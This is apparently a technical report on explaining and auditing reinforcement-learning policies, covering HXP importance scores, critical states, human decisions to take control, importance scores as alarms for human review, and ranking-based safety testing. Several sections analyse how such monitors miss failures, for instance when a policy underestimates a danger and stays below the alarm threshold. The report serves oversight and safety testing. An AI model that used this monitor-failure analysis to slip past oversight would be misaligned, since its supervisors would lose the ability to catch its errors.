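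The scores can reflect effects that take several steps to appear. In another test, four drones had to spread out over a windy grid with trees, and the condition was that one of them, Yellow, earned the maximum reward. Yellow's first action took it closer to another drone and scored −0.339. Its second action, which scored 0.475, was risky but was the only one available that started to move Yellow away from the other drone.

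### How the question changes the answer

The parcel robot shows how much the scores depend on the question. Suppose its moves always succeed, and it goes straight on in the hall (A), on the landing (B) and at the fork (C). The auditor can ask whether the robot has delivered the parcel within 21, 30 or 120 steps, or whether it has fallen within 30 steps. Once a run finishes, it stays in its final state.

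| State | Delivered, 21 steps | Delivered, 30 steps | Delivered, 120 steps | Fallen, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open hall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, landing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C, fork | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With 21 steps, only the straight route from the hall arrives in time, so a harmless decision in an open hall gets the highest possible score. With 30 steps, every route from the hall arrives and the score drops to 0. On the landing, the long detour to the left fails at 30 steps but succeeds at 120, which halves the score for going straight on. All these scores are correct, but someone who saw only the first column would worry needlessly about the hall.

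A broad condition can hide what the auditor cares about. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes two eight-move paths across a frozen lake. Both reach the goal, avoid the holes and satisfy a rule that a certain event, if it occurs, must be followed by a reset. One path triggers the event and then resets. The other never triggers it, so it satisfies the rule without showing that the agent can reset. An auditor who asked HXP only about reaching the goal would learn nothing about resets without asking about them separately. Saulières and colleagues suggest applying many conditions to the same run for a fuller explanation, although each one needs a new computation.

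### What an exact score costs

HXP works with policies trained by any algorithm. It needs to query the policy in any state the program reaches, and its definitions assume that the policy always picks the same action in the same state. The hardest requirement to meet is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action.

For Frozen Lake, the transition model is part of the game's rules. In the board game Connect4, it depends on how the opponent plays, and Saulières and colleagues didn't know the probabilities for an average player. For their approximations, they assumed the opponent's most likely reply was the move chosen by another agent they had trained. In the drone problem, they let the wind vary only for the drone under study and fixed it in its most likely direction for the other three, so even the "exhaustive" drone scores describe a simplified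 problem. For a real robot, someone would have to build the transition model, and any errors would carry over to the scores.

The computation also grows quickly with the horizon. If each step has $b$ possible outcomes, the program may have to examine $b^k$ scenarios over $k$ steps for each action. Frozen Lake has three outcomes per step, which gives 243 scenarios over five steps and 531,441 over twelve. Connect4 has up to seven replies per turn, which gives up to 16,807 scenarios over five steps and almost 14 billion over twelve. With three outcomes per step, the parcel robot's 300-step log would need about $10^{143}$ scenarios.

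Saulières and colleagues prove that a general shortcut to exact scores is unlikely to exist. They imagine an agent that jumps at random around a network of points and colours each point it visits red. The condition is that the red points form a clique, meaning that every red point is linked to every other. The probability of meeting this condition after $k$ steps gives the number of cliques of size $k$, so a fast way to compute the probability would also be a fast way to count cliques. Counting cliques is complete for the complexity class #W[1], so computing utility is #W[1]-hard. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, no algorithm can compute utility in a time that is some function of $k$ multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size.

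This is a worst-case result. A lake with 100 cells has only 100 positions, so a program could merge all scenarios that reach the same cell at the same step. The work would then grow only in proportion to the horizon. Merging helps much less in Connect4 or with several drones, where scenarios lead to a vast number of different states.

### Approximate scores

To save time, Saulières and colleagues let the environment vary for the first few steps of each scenario and then assumed the most likely outcome for the last $n$ steps. They averaged the results over 1,000 five-step runs for each condition.

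| Problem | Exact, seconds per run | Last four steps fixed, seconds per run | Same top action as exact, average over all $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.006 | 0.001 | 86.91% |
| Drones, one drone's outcome | 28.19 | 0.81 | 86.57% |
| Drones, all four drones' outcome | 27.69 | 0.80 | 88.93% |
| Connect4 | 21.51 | 0.33 | 76.19% |

The approximation can also be slower than computing the exact scores. For one lost game of Connect4, fixing only the last step took 7.5 seconds, compared with 6.74 seconds for the exact scores, because the program had to run the opponent's neural network to find the most likely reply.

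Saulières and colleagues also report an average similarity of at least 0.918 between exact and approximate scores, and conclude that the approximation is good. But the measure is lenient, because it divides the distance between the two sets of scores by the largest possible distance. In the Frozen Lake run above, the roughest approximation overstates the key score by almost half but still has a similarity of about 0.94, and replacing every score with zero would give 0.86.

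Agreement on the top action is a better measure for an auditor, because the top action is what HXP shows her. In almost a quarter of the Connect4 runs, the approximation picked a different top action than the exact calculation did. In the lost game, the exact scores for the last two actions were 0.234 and 0.256. Fixing the last four steps gave 0.5 and 0.393 instead, which reversed their order. An auditor would therefore benefit from checking every action with a score near the top.

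In their slides *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) describe another approximation, which keeps only the $m$ most likely outcomes at every step. Randomly sampling scenarios seems a natural alternative, but neither version does this. With 100 random scenarios per action, the standard error of each utility would be at most 0.05, however long the horizon. However, 100 scenarios would usually miss a rare outcome, such as one with a probability of one in 1,000.

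### Working backwards through a long run

For longer runs, *Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates* (Saulières et al., 2024) keeps the scores exact but shortens the horizon. Its method, Backward HXP, first scores only the last $l$ actions of the run, with a horizon of $l$ steps. It picks the highest-scoring action, turns the state in which the agent took it into a new condition, and scores the $l$ actions before that state against the new condition. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the run or a state with a utility of zero.

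The 2023 slides explain this with a man called Bob, whose state has five yes-or-no features, including whether he is hungry and whether his fridge is full. The user asks why Bob is not hungry at the end of the day. The most important late action is eating. Bob ate when he was hungry, unhappy, not tired and out of fuel, and his fridge was full. Using all five features as the next condition would be far too specific, so the program looks for a smaller set that is enough. It keeps "hungry with a full fridge" because at least 80% of the states that fit this description are as useful for ending up not hungry as Bob's actual state was. Eight states fit, so at least seven must meet this standard. The most important action for reaching the new condition is shopping, so the explanation is that Bob is not hungry because he went shopping and then ate.

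The program finds such a condition by starting with all the features and dropping each one in turn if the rest still meet the threshold. More than one condition may meet the threshold, but the program uses only the first it finds. Checking every state that fits a condition takes a lot of computation, so in the experiments the program checked at most ten sampled states each time. With only ten samples, a condition that should fail a 70% threshold because just 60% of its states qualify would still pass about 38% of the time.

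The number of scenarios per action depends on the segment length, not the length of the run. With $l=3$, Connect4 needs at most 343 scenarios per action. Saulières and colleagues prove that for a fixed segment length and number of state features, the total time grows linearly with the length of the run. It can still grow very quickly with the number of features, and they prove that finding the new conditions is a hard counting problem. Their test runs had only about a dozen actions, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on a 300-step log.

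#### What the backward runs found

Explaining a 12-action Frozen Lake run took 2 seconds with $l=4$. The last action scored highest for winning, at 0.114. The program turned the state before that action into the condition "13 squares from the start", and a move down at step 9 scored highest for reaching it, at 0.102. The next condition fixed the agent's exact position, its previous position and the position of a nearby hole. After that, every score was within 0.001 of zero, and the "most important" action in the segment scored 0.0. An auditor who saw only the highlighted steps would not know that this action made no difference.

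Explaining a Connect4 game took 10 seconds with $l=3$. Three of the four highlighted moves helped to build the winning diagonal, although the program had considered the win itself only for the last three moves. But the second new condition was so specific that it fixed the entire board, and no score in the two earliest segments was above 0.003. Explaining a drone run took 13 seconds, and the highlighted actions reflected the drone's strategy of moving away from trees and other drones. The slides report longer times with $l=4$, at 112 seconds for a Connect4 game and 370 seconds for a 14-action run in a grid with moving obstacles.

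Neighbouring segments can overlap, so these runs also show the same action scored under different conditions. In Frozen Lake, step 10 scored 0.012 for winning and 0.087 for being 13 squares from the start, with the same horizon. In the drone run, changing the condition moved step 3 from helpful (0.053) to harmful (−0.036) and step 4 from harmful (−0.013) to helpful (0.023).

Saulières and colleagues warn that the notion of a cause weakens as the method works backwards. The first new condition is a possible cause of the outcome, the next is a possible cause of that possible cause, and so on. For the parcel robot, the auditor could reasonably trust a link from the fall to the last turn on the landing, but she should treat a link to a turn 40 steps earlier as a lead and test it by changing that turn in a simulator.

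### Why the scores are hard to reuse

HXP suits an investigation after an incident because the auditor already has the run, knows the outcome and can wait even 370 seconds for an explanation. But none of the experiments tested whether the highlighted actions help people find faults. Saulières and colleagues judged HXP's explanations themselves, on small problems where they could often see the right answer in the pictures.

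The method is much harder to use for monitoring. Computing the exact drone scores took about 5.6 seconds per action, which is too slow for a robot that acts once a second. Fixing the last four steps reduced this to about 0.16 seconds, but made the scores less reliable. Backward HXP can't run live because it starts from the end of the run. Someone who wants to look ahead could use another method, from *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Bannay, 2023), which predicts the best, worst and most likely scenarios from a given state. It approximates the worst case by training a second policy that controls the environment as a hostile opponent.

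Storing HXP's scores for later use would not solve the problem either. A score of 0.3 can't be interpreted without its condition and horizon, and the default horizon changes with the length of the run. The same turn on the landing could get different scores from a 40-step log and a 300-step log, even when the auditor asks the same question about both, so one alarm threshold wouldn't work for both. A team could avoid this by always asking about a fall within 30 steps, and could then keep a table of scores or train a network to predict them. But the table wouldn't help an auditor who later wanted to know why a delivery was late, and the team would have to recompute it whenever they retrained the policy.

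## Critical states, the decision to deploy and the decision to take control

A monitor's alarm needs a score that means the same thing in every run. Huang and colleagues apply such a score to both decisions from the opening section. Before deployment, a person watches how the policy acts in its critical states, the states where its own score is high, and decides whether to use it. If she does, she uses what she saw to decide when to take control.

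### Two ways to find a critical state

The first definition sets a threshold $t$ on the best-minus-mean action gap. If $\bar Q^\pi(s)$ is the mean Q-value of all the actions in state $s$, the critical states are

$$C_\pi=\{s \;:\; \max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\bar Q^\pi(s)>t\}$$

The other definition needs only the policy's action probabilities. It uses their entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and counts a state as critical if the entropy is low:

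$$C_\pi=\{s \;:\; \mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s))<t\},\qquad \mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log_2\pi(a|s)$$

Low entropy is a sign of importance only if training encourages the policy to act randomly when the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, in which case every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward.

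Suppose that the parcel robot, trained in this way, picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. The two definitions then give these results.

| State | Straight, left, right | Entropy, bits | Best minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open hall | 39%, 32%, 29% | 1.57 | 0.17 |
| B, landing | 99.97%, 0.03%, almost 0 | 0.004 | 22.7 |
| C, fork | 50%, 50%, almost 0 | 1.00 | 20 |

The landing and the fork are both critical with a gap threshold of 10, but only the landing is critical with an entropy threshold of 0.5 bits. The fork would have an entropy of 1 bit whether the wrong turn lost 20 points or 60, because the robot almost never takes that turn in either case.

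Huang and colleagues found the Q-value definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands, the policy can vary its commands beyond the cap without changing how the car turns.

Outside this kind of training, the entropy rule can even select the less critical states. *CARL* (2025) measures criticality in a language-model search agent as the standard deviation of the final reward when only the action at one state varies. About 10% of states had a standard deviation above 0.4, and the highly critical states had *higher* entropy than the rest. This is partly built into the measure, since the reward can't vary much if the agent nearly always samples the same action. Still, the low-entropy rule needs to be checked before it is used on a new kind of agent.

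### Pong with deliberate errors

Huang and colleagues ran two user studies. The first used the game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball, to test how people respond to different faults in a set of critical states. The researchers put the sets together by hand so that each had at most one fault. One set was correct. Others left out a critical state, included a state that wasn't critical (in a mild and a stronger version), or showed the paddle moving the wrong way. A sixth group of participants saw no states and was told only that the policy won 95% of its games.

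The 72 participants, about 12 per condition, rated how much they trusted the policy, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. They also said whether they would take control in each of six situations shown in pictures. They had generally agreed that two of these situations were critical.

People who saw a wrong action rated the policy significantly worse on all three questions than people who saw the correct set. Missing or superfluous critical states did not significantly change the ratings. People who saw sets with these errors tended to take control somewhat more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). This is a poor result for auditing, because a missing critical state may be the only visible sign that the policy doesn't recognise a danger.

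People also intervened too often. Almost half of those who had watched the policy act correctly in similar states still said they would take control in a critical situation.

### Two driving policies

The second study used two real trained policies, which steered a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 time steps on average. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once per 640. Their crash rates were close, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled.

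To choose which states to show, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each policy, took the 10% with the largest action gaps, grouped them into ten clusters and kept the most critical state from each. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies in one of three ways: in these ten states, in randomly selected states or in one minute of ordinary driving.

People who saw critical states tended to rate the better policy higher on every question, including whether they would deploy it. The difference was statistically significant for one question, whether they agreed with the policy about which states were critical, but not for trust or deployment.

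The results for taking control were stronger. Across seven critical situations, people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not make this distinction. However, the test pooled the seven situations, so it doesn't establish that people would have stepped in where the worse policy failed. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy, which is only desirable if they still step in when they need to. Participants also answered questions about pictures rather than driving, with no time pressure and no long uneventful stretch beforehand.

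### From critical states to an alarm

In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the person decides when to take control, without an alarm, by comparing the states she considers critical with the policy's critical states. She leaves the policy alone in states that don't matter to her. She trusts it in states that are in both sets, because she has already approved what it does there. She takes control in states that she considers critical but that are not among the policy's critical states.

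An alarm that goes off when the policy's score is high alerts the person supervising in states that the policy already scores as important, and does nothing in the states where she most needs to step in. A high score doesn't mean that a mistake is likely, only that one would have serious consequences. The alarm is still tempting because it picks out those moments for someone who can't watch ten robots at once.

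Suppose a fleet of parcel robots takes 100,000 steps a day, and the monitoring program sends the top 1% by importance, or 1,000 steps, to a reviewer. At 30 seconds each, checking them takes her more than eight hours. If 1,000 of the day's steps are on the landing, where a mistake loses 60 points, they fill the whole list. A good policy might make only one mistake in 1,000 steps there, so she would spend her day approving 999 correct decisions to find it.

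Another 500 steps are at a glass door, where the robots get stuck 10% of the time and lose 10 points each time. The remaining 98,500 are in open halls, where 1% of decisions are mistakes and each mistake loses 0.3 points. Multiplying the loss from a mistake by its probability gives an expected loss per step of 0.06 points on the landing, 1 at the glass door and 0.003 in the halls. Which 1,000 steps the reviewer gets depends on which figure the program uses to rank them.

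| Ranked by | Steps flagged | Expected mistakes among them | Expected points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a mistake | 1,000 on the landing | 1 | 60 |
| Chance of a mistake | 500 at the door, 500 in halls | 55 | 501.5 |
| Expected loss | 500 at the door, 500 on the landing | 50.5 | 530 |

Ranking steps only by the chance of a mistake finds the most mistakes but leaves out every landing step. Ranking by expected loss keeps half of the landing steps and all of the door steps. Someone who considers even one fall unacceptable could reasonably assign falls a higher loss until the landing steps ranked first again, but she would have to accept missing about 50 stuck robots a day.

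### Estimating the chance of a mistake

The probabilities in this example are invented, and a real monitor would need a source for them. An older experiment gives some idea of how accurate they need to be. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained agent advise a learning agent on a limited number of steps (1,000 in Pac-Man, about half the length of one well-played game). The teacher gave advice either in states with a large action gap, or only in those states where the learner was also about to choose a different action from the teacher's. The second approach consistently led to faster learning.

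That version required the learner to announce its next action. When the teacher had to predict the action instead, it did better than with importance alone if at least 79% of its predictions were correct. At 61% it did slightly worse, because wrong predictions wasted some advice and delayed the rest, so using a rough estimate of the learner's errors can be worse than using none. The experiment measured learning speed, not accidents, and the teachers were programs, which don't get tired as people do.

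Whether to call a person also depends on the cost of interrupting her and how good her answer is likely to be. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates this trade-off for a robot that has just failed and has a diagnosis that is right with probability $p$. In its main example, the person answers correctly 80% of the time. Acting on the diagnosis has an expected cost of $11-10p$, and asking first has an expected cost of $6-1.5p$, which includes a fixed cost of 3 for the interruption. The robot should ask at $p=0.4$, where asking has an expected cost of 5.4 and acting 7.0, but it should act at $p=0.8$. The break-even point is about $p=0.59$. It falls to 0.24 if the interruption cost doubles to 6, and if that cost is 10, the robot should never ask.

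### When the policy is wrong about what matters

An estimate of error can correct a list that is full of well-handled states, but only if the importance scores are right. The robot in the opening section had never fallen, and it valued the right turn on the landing at 9.5 instead of −50. With that error, its best-minus-mean gap there drops from 22.7 to 2.8, and its entropy rises from 0.004 to 0.96 bits because it now turns right about 38% of the time. At the thresholds used above, the landing is not critical under either definition, although the robot falls there on more than a third of its visits.

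An auditor might catch this error, because she can see that the critical states include the fork but not the landing, and ask why. The Pong study suggests that she may well miss the omission if she looks only at the states she is shown. She would do better to list the dangerous states herself first and then look up the policy's score for each. A monitor who relies on the alarm has no such chance, because the same error that makes the robot fall also keeps the score below the threshold.

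An agent may perform well overall and still underestimate the importance of some situations. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) trained a Pong agent whose network appeared to do this, even though the agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21.

A better policy's Q-values would help, if such a policy exists. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, compared the two sources in Pac-Man, again with a program as the teacher. When the learner used its own action gaps to decide when to ask for attention, it raised many false alarms. But when the teacher then checked whether the state mattered, the learner learned about as well as under constant watching, and the teacher looked at about 64,700 states instead of 72,400. The saving grew to about 92,000 states when the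 learner had practised for 300 games beforehand instead of 100, so its scores were a more useful trigger once it needed less help.

Amir and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, in which the learner asked when its action gap was small, on the theory that a small gap meant it was unsure what to do. This rule rarely picked out important states. A small gap alone doesn't show whether the agent is undecided or little is at stake.

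### How well scores work as alarms

Grushin and colleagues provide the most direct test of importance scores as a trigger for oversight. They define true criticality as the expected loss of return from replacing the policy's actions with random ones for $n$ steps, starting at time $t$:

$$c(t,n;\pi)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[R_\gamma]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is the discounted return and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with the random steps inserted. Estimating true criticality takes repeated simulation, which is too slow for live use. They therefore ran 1,000 simulated games per agent to learn how it relates to a score that is quick to compute, the gap between the best and worst Q-values or log action probabilities. The result is a lookup table of safety margins. A margin of 4 means that, with about 95% confidence, four random actions would not reduce the return by more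 than a tolerance the user has chosen. Gathering the data for two agents in each of two games took about a week on one computer, but reading a margin from the table is almost instant. A margin is also easier to interpret than a raw gap and can serve as a fixed alarm threshold.

In Beamrider, a shooting game, the quick score on the step just before the agent lost its ship was in the top 5% of all scores for 47% of losses with one agent and 22% with the other. Flagging steps at random would catch 5%, so the scores carry information about danger, but flagging the top 5% still misses 53% and 78% of the losses. Reviewing the flagged steps would also be a lot of work. If a game lasts 2,000 steps, the top 5% over 100 games comes to 10,000 steps, of which at most 47 would be the last step before a loss. A warning on that step may also come too late for a person to do anything.

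True criticality can also fail to flag a state where the policy makes a bad choice, as Grushin and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot always turns right on the landing, its return from there is −50, while a random action averages about −12.7. True criticality is then −37.3, because almost any departure from the policy is an improvement. They rely on the quick score staying high in such cases, since the agent has usually learned from similar situations that the choice matters. But *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper of theirs, notes that a policy may not detect its own failings. The quick score may therefore not be high for a robot that has never fallen, because it has had no similar situations to learn from.

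They left a study with human supervisors to future work, and the search for this report found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested importance scores as triggers for human review. The closest recent work changes either the trigger or the responder. *ACRO* (2026) uses a robot's last eight Q-values to estimate directly the chance that its run will fail. On the runs used to set its threshold, it detected 76% of failures in one simulator and 85% in another, but it also raised an alarm in about one in five runs that would have succeeded. If 5% of runs fail, only about one alarm in six is real at the lower detection rate. That may be tolerable in *ACRO*, where the robot responds by backing up to an earlier position on its own, but a human reviewer would soon learn to ignore the alarm. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) trains a program to decide when to alert people supervising delivery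 drones, and for how long. So far it has used only simulated users, and tests with real ones are planned.

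## Ranking decisions before deployment and testing where they matter

An alarm built on Q-values fails where the policy's own estimates are wrong. An auditor with a simulator can also measure importance by changing the policy's decisions and seeing which changes make its runs fail. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) does this for all the states a policy visits and produces a single ranked list. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) instead computes a ranking from a model of the environment and uses that ranking to decide where to test the policy.

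### Counting passes and failures

Programmers use spectrum-based fault localisation to find bugs. A tool runs a program on many tests and records which lines each test executes. A line looks suspicious if failing tests execute it more often than passing tests do. Pouget and colleagues apply the same kind of counting to policies, with states in place of lines of code.

The method starts with a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition for passing, such as earning at least a certain reward. It then runs the policy many times. When a run first reaches a state, there is a fixed probability, usually 0.2, that the program replaces the policy's action with the default action. The program makes the same choice if the run returns to that state. When the run ends, the program labels it a pass or a fail. For each state, it counts passes and failures separately for runs that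 took the default action there and runs that kept the policy's action, leaving out runs that never reached the state.

Suppose 30 runs of the parcel robot cross the landing, the default is a random action, and a run passes if the robot delivers the parcel without a long detour. Six runs take the default action on the landing, and each of the three possible actions comes up twice. The two runs where the robot goes straight ahead pass. The other four fail, because the robot arrives late in the two where it turns left and falls in the two where it turns right. Of the 24 runs that keep the policy's action on the landing, four fail because of replacements elsewhere. Another 30 runs go through the open hall, also with 22 passes and eight failures in total.

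| State | Default, passed | Default, failed | Policy's action, passed | Policy's action, failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, landing | 2 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 0.58 |
| A, open hall | 5 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 0.14 |

The score here is the Ochiai measure, one of four formulas that Pouget and colleagues borrow from software testing. If $d_p$ and $d_f$ are the passes and failures with the default action, and $k_f$ is the failures with the policy's action kept, the score is

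$$\frac{d_f}{\sqrt{(d_f+k_f)(d_f+d_p)}}$$

For the landing, this is $4/\sqrt{8\times 6}$, or about 0.58.

The paper's printed definitions put the runs that *kept* the policy's action in the numerator. Taken literally, they give the hall 0.51 and the landing 0.29, which is the wrong way round for a measure of importance, so the labels need to be swapped. But the literal score would also be useful to an auditor. Suppose the robot has a fault and always turns right on the landing, so that all 24 runs that keep its action fail. The landing's importance score drops from 0.58 to 0.31, because replacing a bad decision does less harm, and its literal score rises from 0.29 to 0.93. Ranking by importance finds the decisions that the policy's success depends on, while ranking by the literal score finds those that tend to accompany its failures.

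The method takes little compute because each run tests many replacements at once. Pouget and colleagues used 1,000 runs for each Atari game and 5,000 for each of the other two environments, and computing a ranking took 10 to 36 minutes. Simulating each action separately, as in the opening section, would take 90,000 runs to score one 300-step log. The method also doesn't need access to the policy's network or Q-values.

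However, the counts are useful only if runs return to the same states. Two Atari screens are rarely identical, so the program shrinks each one to a grey image of 18 × 14 pixels and treats matching images as one state. Any state that no run visits gets the lowest possible score, so a monitoring program that used the list would raise no alerts in unfamiliar states, where the policy may be least reliable.

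### Checking the ranking by pruning

Nobody knows the true ranking for a large policy, so Pouget and colleagues check theirs indirectly. They build a pruned policy that keeps the original policy's actions in the top-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else. They then restore the original actions in more states, in order of rank, and measure how quickly the return recovers. If the ranking is good, restoring them in a few states should be enough to recover the return.

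The table shows how much of the original policy had to be kept to recover 90% of its performance when the default was to repeat the previous action. For comparison, the policy's actions were also restored in a random order of states.

| Environment | States kept, ranked | States kept, random order | Steps using the policy, ranked | Steps using the policy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
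| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The columns for steps matter because some states come up far more often than others. In StarGunner, the pruned policy uses the original policy in only 40% of states but on 99% of steps, so it is hardly any simpler. Seventeen of the 23 Atari games reached the 90% mark, and in 13 of those the pruned policy used the original on at least 84% of steps. Breakout is the only environment where the pruned policy took the default action in 90% of states at the 90% mark, although Pouget and colleagues write that pruned policies "often" do this while performing well. The results also slightly overstate the method's performance, because they use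 whichever of the four formulas did best at each point.

In six games, the pruned policy never reached 90% of the original performance, even with the original policy's actions restored in every ranked state. In Boxing, 75% of the states it visited had not come up during the ranking, so it took the default action in them and recovered only 30% of the original performance. A better way of merging states can help. When Pouget and colleagues described Breakout by the positions of the ball and paddle, the share of steps that needed the original policy fell from 54% to 41%, although the share of states that needed it rose to 40%.

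In another experiment, Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy, which scored 200, with one that had stopped training early and scored 97. In the top-ranked 10% of states, the two policies chose the same action 80% of the time, compared with about 64% across all states. Most of what made the weaker policy worse was therefore further down the list, so auditors should be cautious about reading only the top.

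Pouget and colleagues did not test the ranking with people, and they say that any strong claim about interpretability would need a user study. They instead cite mixed evidence from research on programmers. Some studies suggest that programmers don't work through ranked lists in order, but a later large study found that the tools that produce these lists helped them substantially.

### What the default action hides

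The ranking measures importance relative to the default action, so a different default can produce a different list. On the landing, the random default led to a late delivery or a fall in four runs out of six. If the default is instead to repeat the previous action, and the robot arrives going straight on, the default action is the same as the policy's own choice. The replacement then changes nothing, so the landing looks no more important than the hall.

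The same effect shapes one of the paper's illustrations, a MiniGrid heat map in which turns rank above steps along a straight path. This ranking is reasonable, but it is partly built into the method, because repeating the previous action is harmless while the agent is walking straight.

Pruning can't expose this problem when it uses the same default action as the ranking. If repeating the previous action carries the robot safely across the landing, the pruned policy performs just as well without the original policy's decisions there. An auditor should therefore choose a default that matches the fault she is worried about. Pouget and colleagues suggest testing a self-driving car with "was there a crash?" as the condition and continuing straight ahead as the default. For a sensor glitch that could send the robot in any direction, a random action would be a better default.

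When Pouget and colleagues repeated the experiments with random actions as the default, the pruned policies for Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid no longer recovered 90% of the original performance. The share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 42% to 96% in Pong and from 22% to 61% in CartPole, but fell from 97% to 71% in Phoenix. They conclude that the choice of default does not affect their findings, since most games changed little. That conclusion is fair for whether policies can be pruned at all, but it doesn't establish that the same states rank highest under both defaults, which an auditor would need to know.

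### Upper and lower estimates of safety

Pranger and colleagues consider every available action, so they don't have to choose a default. Their method requires a model of the environment as a Markov decision process, a formal safety rule, such as "never fall down the stairwell", and a minimum acceptable probability of obeying that rule.

At first, the program knows nothing about the policy. For each state it calculates two probabilities of staying safe for the next $n$ steps, or indefinitely. The optimistic estimate, $e_{opt}$, assumes that the policy always chooses the safest action, and the pessimistic estimate, $e_{pes}$, assumes that it always chooses the most dangerous one. The true probability must lie between them. The importance of a state is the largest difference that one action there can make to the optimistic estimate:

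$$\mathrm{rank}(s,n)=\max_{a,a'}\big(e_{opt}(s,a,n)-e_{opt}(s,a',n)\big)$$

The program looks up the policy's action in each of the highest-ranked states and deletes all the other actions in those states from the model. It then recalculates the estimates and the ranking, and repeats. A state is safe once its pessimistic estimate reaches the required probability, and unsafe once its optimistic estimate falls below that probability.

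For the parcel robot, suppose that every move succeeds and that the robot can fall only at the landing and the fork. Turning right at either place makes a fall certain, so both have an importance of 1. The hall has an importance of 0 because the robot can still stay safe after any action there. Its pessimistic estimate is also 0, because a policy could take the robot from the hall to the landing and turn right. If two queries show that the policy being tested goes straight on at both the landing and the fork, the program deletes the right turns and every pessimistic estimate rises to 1. This verifies the policy for the whole building without testing it in the hall.

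If the policy turns right on the landing instead, the program marks the landing as unsafe. The states just before it now rank highly, because some of their actions lead to the landing and others lead away from it. The program tests those states next, and the unsafe region grows backwards until it includes every state from which the policy will fall. The program never uses the robot's Q-values, so errors in them can't make it miss the landing.

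#### What the guarantee covers

The verdicts are proofs about the model, so they can be wrong about the real environment if the model is inaccurate. If the model leaves out a wet patch beside the stairwell, for example, the program can label a dangerous policy safe. The method also assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it doesn't cover the deliberately random policies of the previous section. Pranger and colleagues plan to extend the method to such policies.

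They also call their test selection "optimal", meaning that the program always tests the states most critical for safety. This is true under their definition of critical, but it doesn't guarantee that the program finds the most failures per test. They rank states by a best-minus-worst measure, so a single action that always caused a crash, like the brake cut in the opening section, would give every state an importance of 1. The program would then have to query the policy in every state.

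### Results against other test strategies

Pranger and colleagues compared their method with two others. One used the same model and estimates but queried the policy in random states. The other ran the policy from random states and recorded any failures.

The smallest test used a grid of 196 states, with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The ranked method classified every state after 33 queries to the policy, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe, in about 12 seconds. The unranked version had to query the policy in almost every state and took about 26 seconds.

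A larger test, with 25,517 states, used a drone that had to avoid buildings in the wind. The drone's policies had been designed for safety, and those for the three lowest noise levels passed wherever safe behaviour was possible. At the two highest levels, the method found 15 and 775 states where the policy was unsafe but a safe policy existed. Ranking cut the total time from 1,793 seconds to 269 at the lowest noise level, but only from 4,016 to 2,422 at the highest. Random test runs with a budget of 50,000 queries also found failures, averaging 613 and 1,120 at the two highest levels, but could not establish that the remaining states were safe.

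Rare failures are harder to find at random. In a navigation task on a 426-state map of part of Barcelona, random runs found about 13 failing states with 2,000 queries. Both model-based versions classified the whole map. Ranking saved no time for a second policy, which took the best route from everywhere on the map.

The Atari game Skiing has about 2.2 million states, so Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states and tested only 20% of each group. The program marks a whole group unsafe if any test fails, and safe otherwise. With groups of about 25, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the running time from 127 minutes to 86. But it gives up the guarantee, because if one state in a group of 25 is unsafe, testing five at random will miss it 80% of the time.

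None of these experiments included search-based testers, which hunt for failures directly and would have been tougher competition than random runs.

### A ranked list or a map of verdicts

Pouget and colleagues' method requires only a simulator and gives an auditor a ranked list of states that she can keep. She can look up any state on it instantly and check the list's quality directly by pruning. But she can't tell from the list whether the policy is acceptable, because even a policy that crashes on every run has a most important state. She still has to examine what the policy does in that state.

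Pranger and colleagues' method produces a result for every state in the model, with bounds on the probability of staying safe. A monitoring program could store these results and alert someone when the robot enters an unsafe state. The first ranking can also be reused for the next policy, because it depends only on the model and the safety rule. Building the model is probably worth the extra work for a parcel robot with a simple floor plan. Nobody could list the states for a robot that steers by camera, so the ranked list may be the only usable option of the two.

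### Later rankings and tests

Two follow-ups to the fault-localisation ranking have brought limited gains. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the pass and fail counts with an estimate of how much more return the policy's action earns than a random action. In 20 MiniGrid environments with lava, their pruned policies did about as well overall as those from fault localisation.

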